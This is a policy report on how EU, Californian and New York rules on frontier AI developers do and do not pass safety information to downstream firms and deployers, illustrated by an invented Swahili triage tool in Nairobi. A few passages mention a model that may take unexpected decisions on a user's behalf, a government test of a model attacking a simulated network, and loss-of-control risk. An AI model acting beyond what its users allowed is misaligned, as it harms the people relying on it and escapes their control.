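# How frontier AI safety obligations reach deployers in countries without frontier developers

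## Who builds, who deploys, and what a safety assurance is

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models. Hospitals, banks, ministries and software firms in the rest of the world use those models, adapt them to local languages and sell products that run on them. Since 2024 the European Union, South Korea and California have passed laws that require the developers to assess dangers, publish documents or report serious incidents. A clinic in Kenya may depend on the same models, but those laws do not clearly cover it.

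A frontier model is among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. EU law starts with a wider class, general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products. It also defines a stricter category within that class, GPAI models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs there once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

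### The chain from developer to patient

The developer gathers the training data, trains the model, tests it and decides which requests it should refuse. Nobody further down the supply chain sees all of this. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out that every system built on a model inherits the capabilities that training gave it, and that no single application reveals them. One of their examples is sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and if it can, the images can appear wherever the model is used.

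The next party is the host, the company whose computers run the model. It may be the developer or a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, and customers send it requests through an interface called an API. The host can see traffic, outages and, depending on the contract, the text of the requests. It can also add filters, retire a version or close an account. A model is closed if its parameters, the numbers that training produces, stay on the developer's or host's machines. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so it may run on a rented server or a ministry's own computer.

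A downstream provider builds an AI system on a model, usually someone else's, and offers it to others. It writes the standing instructions, designs the interface, connects the databases and decides which answers to block. It sees the model's inputs and outputs. If the model is closed, the provider can change very little of the model itself, though it controls the rest of the system. It learns of the developer's changes to the model only through announcements or its own tests.

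Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further to adapt it to a task, language or customer. The firm that does this is often the downstream provider. It can compare the model before and after fine-tuning, but it cannot see the original training data. It may make a model better at Swahili and unintentionally make it worse at refusing dangerous requests.

The deployer is the organisation, such as a hospital or a ministry, that uses the finished system in its own work. Its staff see real cases and their outcomes. They can switch the system off or change the rules for its use, such as when a nurse overrides it and which patients it never handles. The affected person sees an answer or a place in a queue, perhaps without knowing that a model was involved, and can complain or ask for a second opinion.

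The people who know most about the model therefore know least about the harm, and vice versa. Suppose the system marks a child with meningitis as routine. The cause could be too little Swahili in the training data, a badly worded instruction from the software firm, a fine-tuning run that went wrong, or a nurse who entered only half the symptoms. Each party can check its own part, but finding the cause takes several of them, and they may be in different countries with no contract between them.

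### Countries without a frontier developer

A deploying country is a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer and mainly uses, adapts or builds on imported models. Much of the literature uses the term "middle power" instead. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) divides the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which are all the others to varying degrees.

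Schwab and colleagues count a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if, according to published outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a GPAI model at or above California's threshold by 30 July 2026. They chose this test over one based on wealth because earlier writers had reserved the label "middle power" for the most advanced economies, which excludes Kenya and Nigeria. The twenty jurisdictions in their study range from Kenya and Peru to Japan and Germany, and each must govern models from companies "it cannot license or tax". To count as a middle power in the study, a jurisdiction must also have some weight as a market, regional leader or rule-maker. The term "deploying country" has no such requirement, and it covers many countries without that weight.

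France and Canada are the study's boundary cases, because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train GPAI models. The research group Epoch AI roughly estimates that Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. Its list of models above 10^25, which stops in mid-2025, includes no Cohere model. In October 2026 Mistral introduced a larger model, Mistral Large 4, which has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. The company trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. If each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and the training run used 40 per cent of that capacity, training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Lower-precision arithmetic might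 double that total, which would still be below California's threshold.

The 10^26 line is rough, though. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which cites a post by the company's chief science officer. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has warned that a rule based on 10^26 alone can miss capable models. Since June 2026 the company has proposed 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If Schwab and colleagues had used that lower figure, France would no longer count as a deploying country, but its hospitals would depend on American models just as much. China is the opposite case, since no Chinese model on Epoch AI's list reaches 10^26, yet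 nobody considers China a deploying country. The United Kingdom is debatable because a separate Epoch AI table places Google DeepMind in Britain, but its parent company is American, and Schwab and colleagues count Britain among their twenty. The exact number probably matters less than which government has power over a company while it is still deciding what its model will be able to do.

The EU wrote the most detailed law on GPAI models, but it is the twentieth jurisdiction in the study because no company in any member state has passed the Californian threshold and the strongest models on the European market come from abroad. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that even Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. It says of Europe that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management". When a US export order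 in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, Europeans lost access to them too. Unlike Kenya, the EU has a large enough market to give developers a reason to accept its rules.

### Four things a deployer may want

A safety assurance is information or a commitment that gives a deployer grounds to believe a model is safe enough for a stated use. The use matters because a model that is safe enough to draft appointment reminders may be far from safe enough to decide which patients see a doctor first.

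Some assurances are facts about the model: its training data, the languages it handles, its intended use and its known failures. These come from the developer, and their usefulness varies widely. Mistral reports training Large 4 on more than 160 languages, as Franzen notes, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) covered its release at the end of October, so a firm anywhere can now try it. But the firm cannot judge from the number of languages how well the model handles a Swahili description of chest pain. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI gives more practical information in the release notes for its open-weight model Kimi K3. It warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets ambiguity, and it advises setting explicit limits, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. A downstream provider can act on that advice immediately, though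 it still has to trust the developer that the list of problems is complete.

Deployers need to take less on trust when they have evidence from tests, provided they can see how the testers worked. Schwab and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures what a model does, from verification, which checks whether claims about it hold. For example, a developer might evaluate its own model by measuring its error rate, and an auditor might then verify the published rate. In both cases the test has to resemble the way the model will be used. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. A full break-in took 32 steps, and the model reached step 17 on average. A bank's security team can use that result, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a case of fever in an infant.

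A deployer may also want a promise that carries a remedy if it is broken, such as a refund, damages or the right to leave the contract. A company's commitment to give ninety days' notice before retiring a model is this kind of promise if the customer can claim for a breach; otherwise it is a statement of what the company currently intends.

Another assurance is a warning when something fails after deployment, which becomes less useful each day it is delayed. Somebody has to notice the failure, know who else runs the same model, and have a reason to tell them. Good test results can't replace this warning, because the model, the instructions or the patients may change after the test. A generous refund clause can't replace it either, because it doesn't make the model any safer.

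### Duties owed to somebody else

Laws on frontier models place duties on developers and mostly entitle officials to the resulting information. In Europe, this goes chiefly to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. In California, it goes to the state's own authorities. EU law also gives developers some duties towards firms that build on their models, but a hospital in Mombasa is usually not such a firm. The hospital can read whatever the law requires developers to publish, but it has no right to an answer if a document leaves out what it needs. Kenya's government is hardly better placed, since the country's AI bill was still in committee in the summer of 2026.

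The developers' duties also address different risks from the ones a deployer may need to check. Senate Bill 53 attaches its duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and the EU's stricter class exists for systemic risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. These risks are good reasons to regulate a developer, but a company could meet all these duties without ever measuring how well its model triages patients in Swahili.

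Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of the dispute over whether the benefits of EU law spill over to other countries. On one view, AI compliance is easy to divide by market. The trained model is the same everywhere and only the paperwork differs, so a developer can cheaply give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. On the other view, the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice, the voluntary 2025 code through which signatories show that they meet the law's duties on GPAI models, apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would cost too much, so the European standard becomes the world's. The two views can be reconciled, because safeguards trained into a model travel with it, while developers provide documents where someone can demand them. A firm in Nairobi may well receive a model that European rules have made safer, but without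 the documents to show it.

### An invented example: triage in Nairobi

Suppose a software firm in Nairobi builds a triage assistant to help public clinics sort patients by urgency. The firm and all its figures are invented. A nurse enters the symptoms in Swahili or English, often mixing the two, and the assistant suggests follow-up questions and a rating of emergency, today, or routine. The clinics are the deployers and the firm is the downstream provider.

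The firm builds two versions of the assistant. The first sends each case through an API to a closed model abroad. For the second, the firm downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on past triage notes with the names removed, and runs it on a server in Nairobi. The firm has the same questions about both versions but has to ask different people.

| What the firm needs to know | Kind of assurance | Who could answer for the closed model | Who could answer for the open-weight model |
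|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it rate an emergency as routine in Swahili, and how does that compare with English? | Test evidence | The firm, or the developer if it has tested medical Swahili | The firm, before and after fine-tuning |
| Which failures do people already know about, such as confused drug names? | Facts | The developer | The developer, for the original model only |
| How much Swahili and medical text went into training? | Facts | The developer | The developer, plus the firm for its own notes |
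| Will the model change, and with how much notice? | Promise | The developer or the host | The firm, which decides when to replace its copy |
| Who keeps the patients' words, and for how long? | Promise | The developer and the host | The firm and whoever owns the server |
| Who pays if a fault in the model harms a patient? | Promise | The developer, under the contract | The developer's licence, then the firm |
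| If a hospital in another country finds a dangerous fault, who tells Nairobi? | Warning | The developer, which knows its customers | Possibly nobody, since downloads leave no customer list |

The firm could try to settle the question about Swahili itself, but it would need many test cases. Suppose 2 per cent of visits are emergencies, so that a thousand test visits contain twenty. If the assistant misses one of the twenty, the measured miss rate is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, so the tool could be excellent or lethal. To estimate a miss rate of 5 per cent to within two percentage points either way, the firm needs about 450 emergencies. Unless it can collect emergency cases separately, that means about 23,000 unselected visits in Swahili and as many in English, with a clinician judging each one. With the closed model, the firm would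 also have to consider repeating the tests every time the developer changed something.

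## What the EU makes developers tell firms that build on their models

Article 53 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to give documentation to firms that build on them. The documentation covers less than the article's wording suggests about some of the Nairobi firm's questions, such as which failures the developer knows about and how much Swahili went into training. A firm that sells only in Kenya also probably has no right to the documentation.

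### Two sets of documents

Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. Article 53(1), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires every developer with a GPAI model on the EU market to write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national regulators on request. The developer must also prepare separate documentation for firms that intend to build the model into their own systems, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content.

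The duty towards downstream firms, in point (b), combines a general standard with a minimum list. To meet the standard, the documentation must give those firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to fulfil their own duties under the Act. The minimum list is in Annex XII. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on GPAI models sorts its contents into four groups:

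- the model's intended tasks and the developer's policy on acceptable use
- technical specifications, such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the kinds of input and output
- what a firm needs in order to integrate the model, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools
- the type and origin of the data for training, testing and validation, and how the developer curated it

A developer could supply everything on this list and still fail to meet the standard. For example, a firm that knows a model's architecture and file formats does not have a good understanding of its limitations if it hasn't been told that the model makes far more mistakes in Swahili than in English. The article requires developers to meet both the list and the standard, so a downstream provider can argue that it should receive more than the list. How much more is unsettled, and only the Court of Justice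 of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models that reached the EU market before then, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a firm building on an older model may have to wait for the information.

### How the Code puts the duty into practice

The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for complying with the article. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, Oliver and Bommasani describe three measures, which cover recording the information, providing it and controlling its quality. A signatory must have recorded all the information covered by a standard Model Documentation Form by the time it puts a model on the EU market, but it may use its own format. The form marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers.

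Signatories should give downstream providers the items meant for them without waiting for a request. They provide the other items only when the AI Office asks, either for itself or on behalf of a national authority. The AI Office must give the legal basis for its request and may ask only for what is strictly necessary.

Every signatory must publish a contact address where downstream providers can request more information. The signatory has to supply it if the provider needs it to understand the capabilities and limitations that matter for the provider's own system and to comply with the Act. It must do so within a reasonable time and at most 14 days, "save for exceptional circumstances", which the chapter does not define. This measure does not oblige a developer to run new tests. If a firm in Lisbon asks for the error rate on medical questions in Portuguese and nobody has measured it, the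 developer can truthfully reply that it has no figure.

Signatories must update the documentation when something relevant changes, including when they release a new version of the same model. They keep the earlier documents until ten years after the model went on the market, but they promise downstream providers only the latest documentation. A firm that may later have to prove what the developer told it should save its own copies.

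### Trade secrets

Signatories provide the Form's downstream items to firms, which must keep them confidential under Articles 53(7) and 78 of the Act. They provide anything further only "without prejudice" to intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. A developer can therefore refuse a request for its internal test reports by calling them confidential, and a firm that has never seen the reports will find that claim hard to dispute.

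The Act itself protects developers a little more. In Article 53(1)(b), the exception for trade secrets comes before both the general standard and the Annex XII list. A developer that has not signed the Code could try to use the exception to omit a listed item, although that reading would give the words "at a minimum" little effect.

Confidentiality can also keep a deployer from seeing the Form. If a hospital asks its software supplier for a copy, the supplier may have to refuse or get the developer's permission first. Signatories can avoid this by publishing the information, which the Code encourages them to consider but does not require.

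### Twenty items out of thirty-six

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has 36 named items. Downstream providers receive 20 of them at least in part, and the other 16 go only to the AI Office or national authorities.

| Part of the Form | For downstream providers, at least in part | Only for the AI Office or national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Developer's legal name, model name, release date, EU release date, any earlier models it derives from | Proof of authenticity |
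| Model properties | Architecture, inputs, outputs, size | Design specifications |
| Distribution and licences | Distribution channels, type of licence | None |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable types of system, means of integration, hardware, software | None |
| Training process | None | Main steps of training, reasons for design choices |
| Data | Type, origin, curation methods | How the developer obtained and selected it, amount, scope and main characteristics, checks for unsuitable sources, checks for bias |
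| Computation for training | None | Training time, amount of computation, method of measurement |
| Energy | None | Energy for training, computation when the model is in use, and the method of measurement for each |
| Total | 20 | 16 |

Downstream providers get less precise versions of some of the shared items. For example, the AI Office gets the exact number of parameters, while everyone else gets a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. Most of the 20 items would help an engineer connect the model to other software, but a safety officer would be more interested in several of the 16.

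One of those 16 would answer a question on the Nairobi firm's list. Under "scope and main characteristics", the developer describes in about 200 words the subjects, regions and languages in its training, testing and validation data. A regulator in Brussels can therefore find out whether a model was trained on Swahili medical text, but a firm building a Swahili medical product cannot learn this from the Form. The developer's description of its checks for data bias is also only for authorities.

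Neither the 20 items nor the 16 include any safety-test results, although Article 53(1)(a) requires the technical documentation for authorities to include "the results of its evaluation". The Form refers to testing data but has no space for test results. For GPAI models with systemic risk, the Code covers evaluation results in its separate chapter on safety and security, and that documentation goes to the AI Office.

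A developer can therefore complete every line meant for downstream providers without disclosing any error rates. Of the four kinds of assurance, the Form provides facts about the model but no test evidence. Two items on use come closest, since a developer might usefully write there that nobody should build the model into a system for medical decisions. But for both items the developer can choose to list either what the model is for or what it is not for. It may write only "decision support" and leave the firm to guess whether that includes deciding which patient sees a doctor first.

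There are two reasons to leave test results out. A general medical score is a poor guide to triage in a particular clinic, so the firm would have to test its own system anyway. Detailed results on how testers got past a model's safeguards could also help attackers. Neither reason applies to a table of error rates by language or a list of known failures. The developer may already have both, and even a rough figure could help the Nairobi firm decide whether to start its own large test.

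### A voluntary code with limited legal effect

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A signatory can refer to the Code when the AI Office asks how it fulfils Article 53. A developer that has not signed has the same legal duties but must use other adequate means to show that it fulfils them.

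Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies. Article 53(4) gives a presumption of conformity to companies that follow harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators start by assuming that such a company complies on the points the standard covers. The Code gives no such presumption. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, confirms in its preamble that codes of practice have "limited legal effect".

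The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity within the Union" by approving it through an implementing act, which is a binding legal measure. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act, taking account of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. It can still write common rules if a code proves inadequate. Article 53(4) still mentions "an approved code of practice", apparently a leftover. The changes do not affect what a downstream provider can claim under Article 53, and the 14-day limit remains a promise by the companies that signed the code.

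Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's official list, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21 names but may lag behind new signatures. It includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has made no promise about the Form or the 14 days. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation.

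The list includes no Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI. This affects deploying countries in particular, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. These companies still have to obey the Act if they put models on the EU market, and they must normally appoint a representative in the EU. A downstream provider that uses their models can rely on Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII where they apply, but not on the Code's deadline. Those two provisions do not cover many open-weight models, because Article 53(2) exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk.

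### Complaints to the AI Office

A downstream provider that receives no documentation can complain to the AI Office, which has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published two days earlier, describes the procedure. The firm fills in and signs a form explaining why it counts as a downstream provider and how the developer has broken Articles 53 to 55. It should attach evidence if it can.

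The complaint may be in any official EU language, so a firm in Nairobi could write in English but not in Swahili. The firm must identify itself, although the Commission promises to treat the complaint confidentially. A small company might still hesitate, since the developer could be its only supplier and may be able to guess who complained. The Commission gives each complaint a reference number but has announced no deadline for handling it. It keeps the file for ten years after closing the case, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

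Hospitals and other deployers cannot use this channel unless they also build systems. They cannot complain about missing model documentation through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* either, because it covers AI systems and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. They would have to persuade their software supplier to complain.

### A firm that sells only at home

Article 53(1)(b) requires developers to make the documentation available to "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model, and it sets no geographical limit. Article 3(68) defines a downstream provider as the provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, also without reference to location. On these two provisions alone, the Nairobi firm would qualify.

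Under Article 3(3), a firm is the provider of an AI system only if it places the system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as making a system available for the first time on the Union market, and Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use in the Union. A firm that supplies only Kenyan clinics does neither, so it is not a provider under the Act and has no claim to the documentation, even if the developer sells the same model in Europe and has already completed the Form.

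Article 2(1)(c) complicates this reading. It applies the Act to providers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". If every provider had by definition supplied its system in the EU, Article 2(1)(a) would cover them all and this clause would add nothing for providers. So the lawmakers must have thought that a company could be a provider without supplying its system in the EU. The Nairobi firm could argue that it is such a provider.

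The argument is probably not strong enough. Article 2(1)(c) still requires that the output be used in the EU. Article 53(1)(b) is also meant to help downstream firms comply with their duties under the Act, and a firm that sells only in Kenya has no such duties. The AI Office's complaints channel does not settle the question. It covers only models that developers have placed on the EU market. It sets no condition on where the complainant is based, but the complainant must show that it is a downstream provider.

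The clause on outputs could matter for telemedicine. If a Kenyan clinic sends the assistant's rating to a specialist in Brussels, who uses it to decide how quickly to call the patient, the output is being used in the Union. The Nairobi firm may then fall under the Act even though it has never had a European customer. That would give it a much stronger claim to the documentation, but also a provider's duties.

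### If the firm also sells in the EU

Once the firm sells its assistant to a clinic in Malta, Article 2(1)(a) applies to the firm wherever it is based. The firm is a provider, and also a downstream provider because its system contains someone else's model. It can claim the Annex XII documentation, ask a signatory for more and complain to the AI Office. It can probably claim the documentation before its first sale, because Article 53(1)(b) covers firms that "intend to integrate" a model. The documentation would also be of little use to a new company if it arrived only after the product was on the market.

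If the firm chose the same version of the model for both markets, the documents would also describe the model it uses in Nairobi. Serving one European customer could therefore help the firm learn more about its Kenyan product. It could use what it had read as long as it respected confidentiality.

The duties that come with this are heavy, though, and it would make little sense for a firm to take them on just to receive 20 items on a form. The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, for which providers must manage risks, keep records and have their systems assessed. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Omnibus delayed these duties by 16 months for uses on that list, from August 2026 to December 2027.

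High-risk status brings one further advantage. Article 25(4), which the Omnibus rewrote, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to make a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. This could include test results by language, which the Form omits. But the provider would have to negotiate for them, and a small firm will struggle to get a large developer to change its standard terms.

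A firm entering the EU also has to check whether the developer allows its model to be used there. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission's guidelines treat a model from outside the EU as placed on the Union market once someone sells a system containing it there. The original developer normally counts as the model's provider. If it has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the firm that built the system becomes the provider and has to produce the documentation itself, even though it didn't train the model.

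### When fine-tuning makes a firm a model provider

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a GPAI model also becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than one third of the original model's training computation for the modification. Its duties cover only the modification, so it documents its changes and the new training data, not the whole model.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The threshold still appears to apply. The Omnibus did not replace it, and a later Commission FAQ links responsibility to the level of modification, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Under that FAQ, responsibility also depends on who controls the resulting system, so the threshold may not decide every case.

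The threshold is far above anything the Nairobi firm would do. Suppose its open-weight model has 70 billion parameters and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

One third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. Suppose the firm has 200,000 triage notes of 500 tokens each, or 100 million tokens, and goes through them three times:

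6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 operations

The fine-tuning run uses about 1/17,000 of the computation needed to reach the threshold. To cross it, the firm would have to train on five trillion tokens, or ten billion notes of the same length. A government that trained a foreign model on vast amounts of text in its national languages could conceivably reach the threshold, but it would have EU duties only if it also placed the new model on the EU market.

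The firm may have trouble finding out how much computation was used to train the original model, because this is one of the 16 items that downstream providers do not receive. If so, it can use the fixed amounts that artificialintelligenceact.eu lists, which are a third of 10^23 operations for GPAI models in general and a third of 10^25 for those with systemic risk. The lower amount, 3.3 × 10^22, is more than 250 times what the firm used.

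### What reaches Nairobi

As long as the firm sells only in Kenya, EU law entitles it to very little. It can read the public summary of training content and anything else developers choose to publish. It can also write to the contact address of a signatory such as OpenAI or Google and ask for the downstream part of the Form. The developer may well send it, since the document already exists. If the developer ignores the request, the firm cannot invoke the 14-day limit and probably cannot complain to the AI Office.

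If the firm does receive the Form, it will know how much text the closed model accepts, which kinds of data went into it and what the developer intends it for. It still won't know how much of the data was in Swahili or how often the model mistakes an emergency for a routine case. The Form also doesn't commit the developer to giving notice before the model changes. The most useful item may be the acceptable use policy, because if the developer prohibits medical triage, the firm can choose another model before it collects any test cases.

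## Safety reports on the most capable models, and who may read them

Developers of the most capable models test them for dangers such as helping someone make biological weapons, and laws in the EU and two American states require them to report the results. The EU requires the most detail, but almost all of it goes to officials. Developers in California have to report less, but they must publish most of it on a website, where a firm in Nairobi can read it.

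### What Article 55 adds

For developers of GPAI models with systemic risk, Article 55 of the AI Act adds duties to the documentation requirements in Article 53. Developers must evaluate the model, including by having testers deliberately try to make it misbehave (adversarial testing). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its computers against theft and attack.

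The law limits the risks a developer must consider to systemic risks "at Union level", a phrase that RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines these as risks that are specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and have a significant impact on the Union market. Harm to public health can qualify, but a model's tendency to misread Swahili descriptions of fever almost certainly does not.

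Article 55 applies to a Chinese company that offers an open-weight model in the EU if the model poses systemic risk, because the open-source exemption does not cover such models.

### The framework and the Model Report

The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns Article 55 into ten commitments, which Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises. Most of the information is in two documents: the Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, and the Model Report, which applies that framework to a particular model.

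A signatory's framework sets out how the company identifies and analyses risks, how much risk it will accept and how it decides whether to go ahead with a model. The chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. The framework must also describe who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes between overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and assuring that the management works. An outsider could use this part of the framework to find out whether the people who check a model also decide when to sell it.

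The developer must prepare the Model Report before it puts the model on the EU market. The report describes the model, explains why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, and states the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For each relevant evaluation, the developer includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. It also attaches any reports from outside evaluators, whom the Code normally requires it to appoint.

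Developers should send the AI Office the report by the day they release the model. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim version first. Signatories must update the report when their reasoning no longer holds, and for their most capable models they normally do so at least every six months. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

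A safety officer in Nairobi would learn a lot from those samples, since they show what the developer counted as a pass. The conditions would be useful too. If a developer wrote that its safety case assumes a filter on every request, a customer whose filter is switched off under its contract would know that the safety case no longer covers its system.

### When the public gets a summary

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The signatory may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts under the Code as similarly safe to or safer than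 one already assessed.

The developer first judges what is necessary to publish. The AI Office can disagree, but a hospital has no procedure for doing so. The necessity test also concerns systemic risk, so a clinic's need to know about medical errors is not a reason to publish.

The full Model Report stays with the authorities. Under Article 55, officials must keep everything they obtain confidential, including trade secrets. The EU's general law on access to documents gives a right to request documents to EU citizens and to people and companies based in the EU. The institutions may choose whether to consider requests from anyone else, such as a Kenyan firm. Even a hospital in Lyon, which has the right, would probably be refused the report under the exception for commercial interests.

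### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places extra duties on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework on its website, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures the model against theft. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

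Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report lists the languages the model supports, its kinds of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must also give a "natural person" a way to contact the company, and the law does not require that person to live in California. A large developer adds summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part. It may put all this in a longer document, such as a system card, which is a developer's public report on a model's tests.

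The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must keep the full text for five years. Only the state's attorney general can sue under these provisions, and can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A Nairobi firm that noticed a false statement could therefore only report it.

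New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. It has the same computation and revenue thresholds as California's law and also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also setting up an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, and the office will publish annual reports. These could help foreign readers, because a regulator with access to several companies can compare those companies.

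| Document | Who must write it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| EU framework | Developers of models with systemic risk that follow the Code | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| EU Model Report | The same developers, for each model | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California framework | Large frontier developers | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| California transparency report | All frontier developers, for each new frontier model | Anyone, apart from redactions |
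| California summary of risks from a company's own internal use of its models | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

California also keeps some documents secret, exempting the summaries in the last row from its public records law. The difference between the two systems therefore comes from how each delivers information. A company cannot easily publish a framework for Californians alone, but a report it sends to an office in Brussels reaches other readers only if somebody decides to release it.

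### What the publication duties leave out

California's definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. If a triage tool caused one death in each of 60 clinics, the deaths would not be a single incident and would not fit the list, so the developer would have no duty to assess that danger in its report.

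The computation threshold excludes some models entirely. According to Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below it. California's duty to publish a report for each frontier model may therefore not have covered them, although Anthropic can publish reports anyway. By mid-2025, no Chinese model on Epoch AI's list had reached the threshold. If the Nairobi firm chooses a Chinese open-weight model for its second version, it may find no document that either state required.

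The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares companies' published frameworks with the Code's measures and shows a similar gap. It lists frameworks from five of the eight developers it covers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), but none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The last three publish models that a firm with little money can download and run itself.

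### Reading a system card in Nairobi

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 is unusually relevant to the firm because it includes results on both Swahili and health. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date, but they show what a buyer can and cannot infer from such a card.

OpenAI tested GPT-5 in different languages using professional translations of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The reasoning version answered about 88 per cent correctly in Swahili, 91 per cent in Spanish and 81 per cent in Yoruba. It therefore made about 12 mistakes per hundred questions in Swahili, a third more than the 9 it made in Spanish. The exam questions are also in careful written Swahili, so the score may not hold for a nurse who types half a sentence in Swahili and the rest in English.

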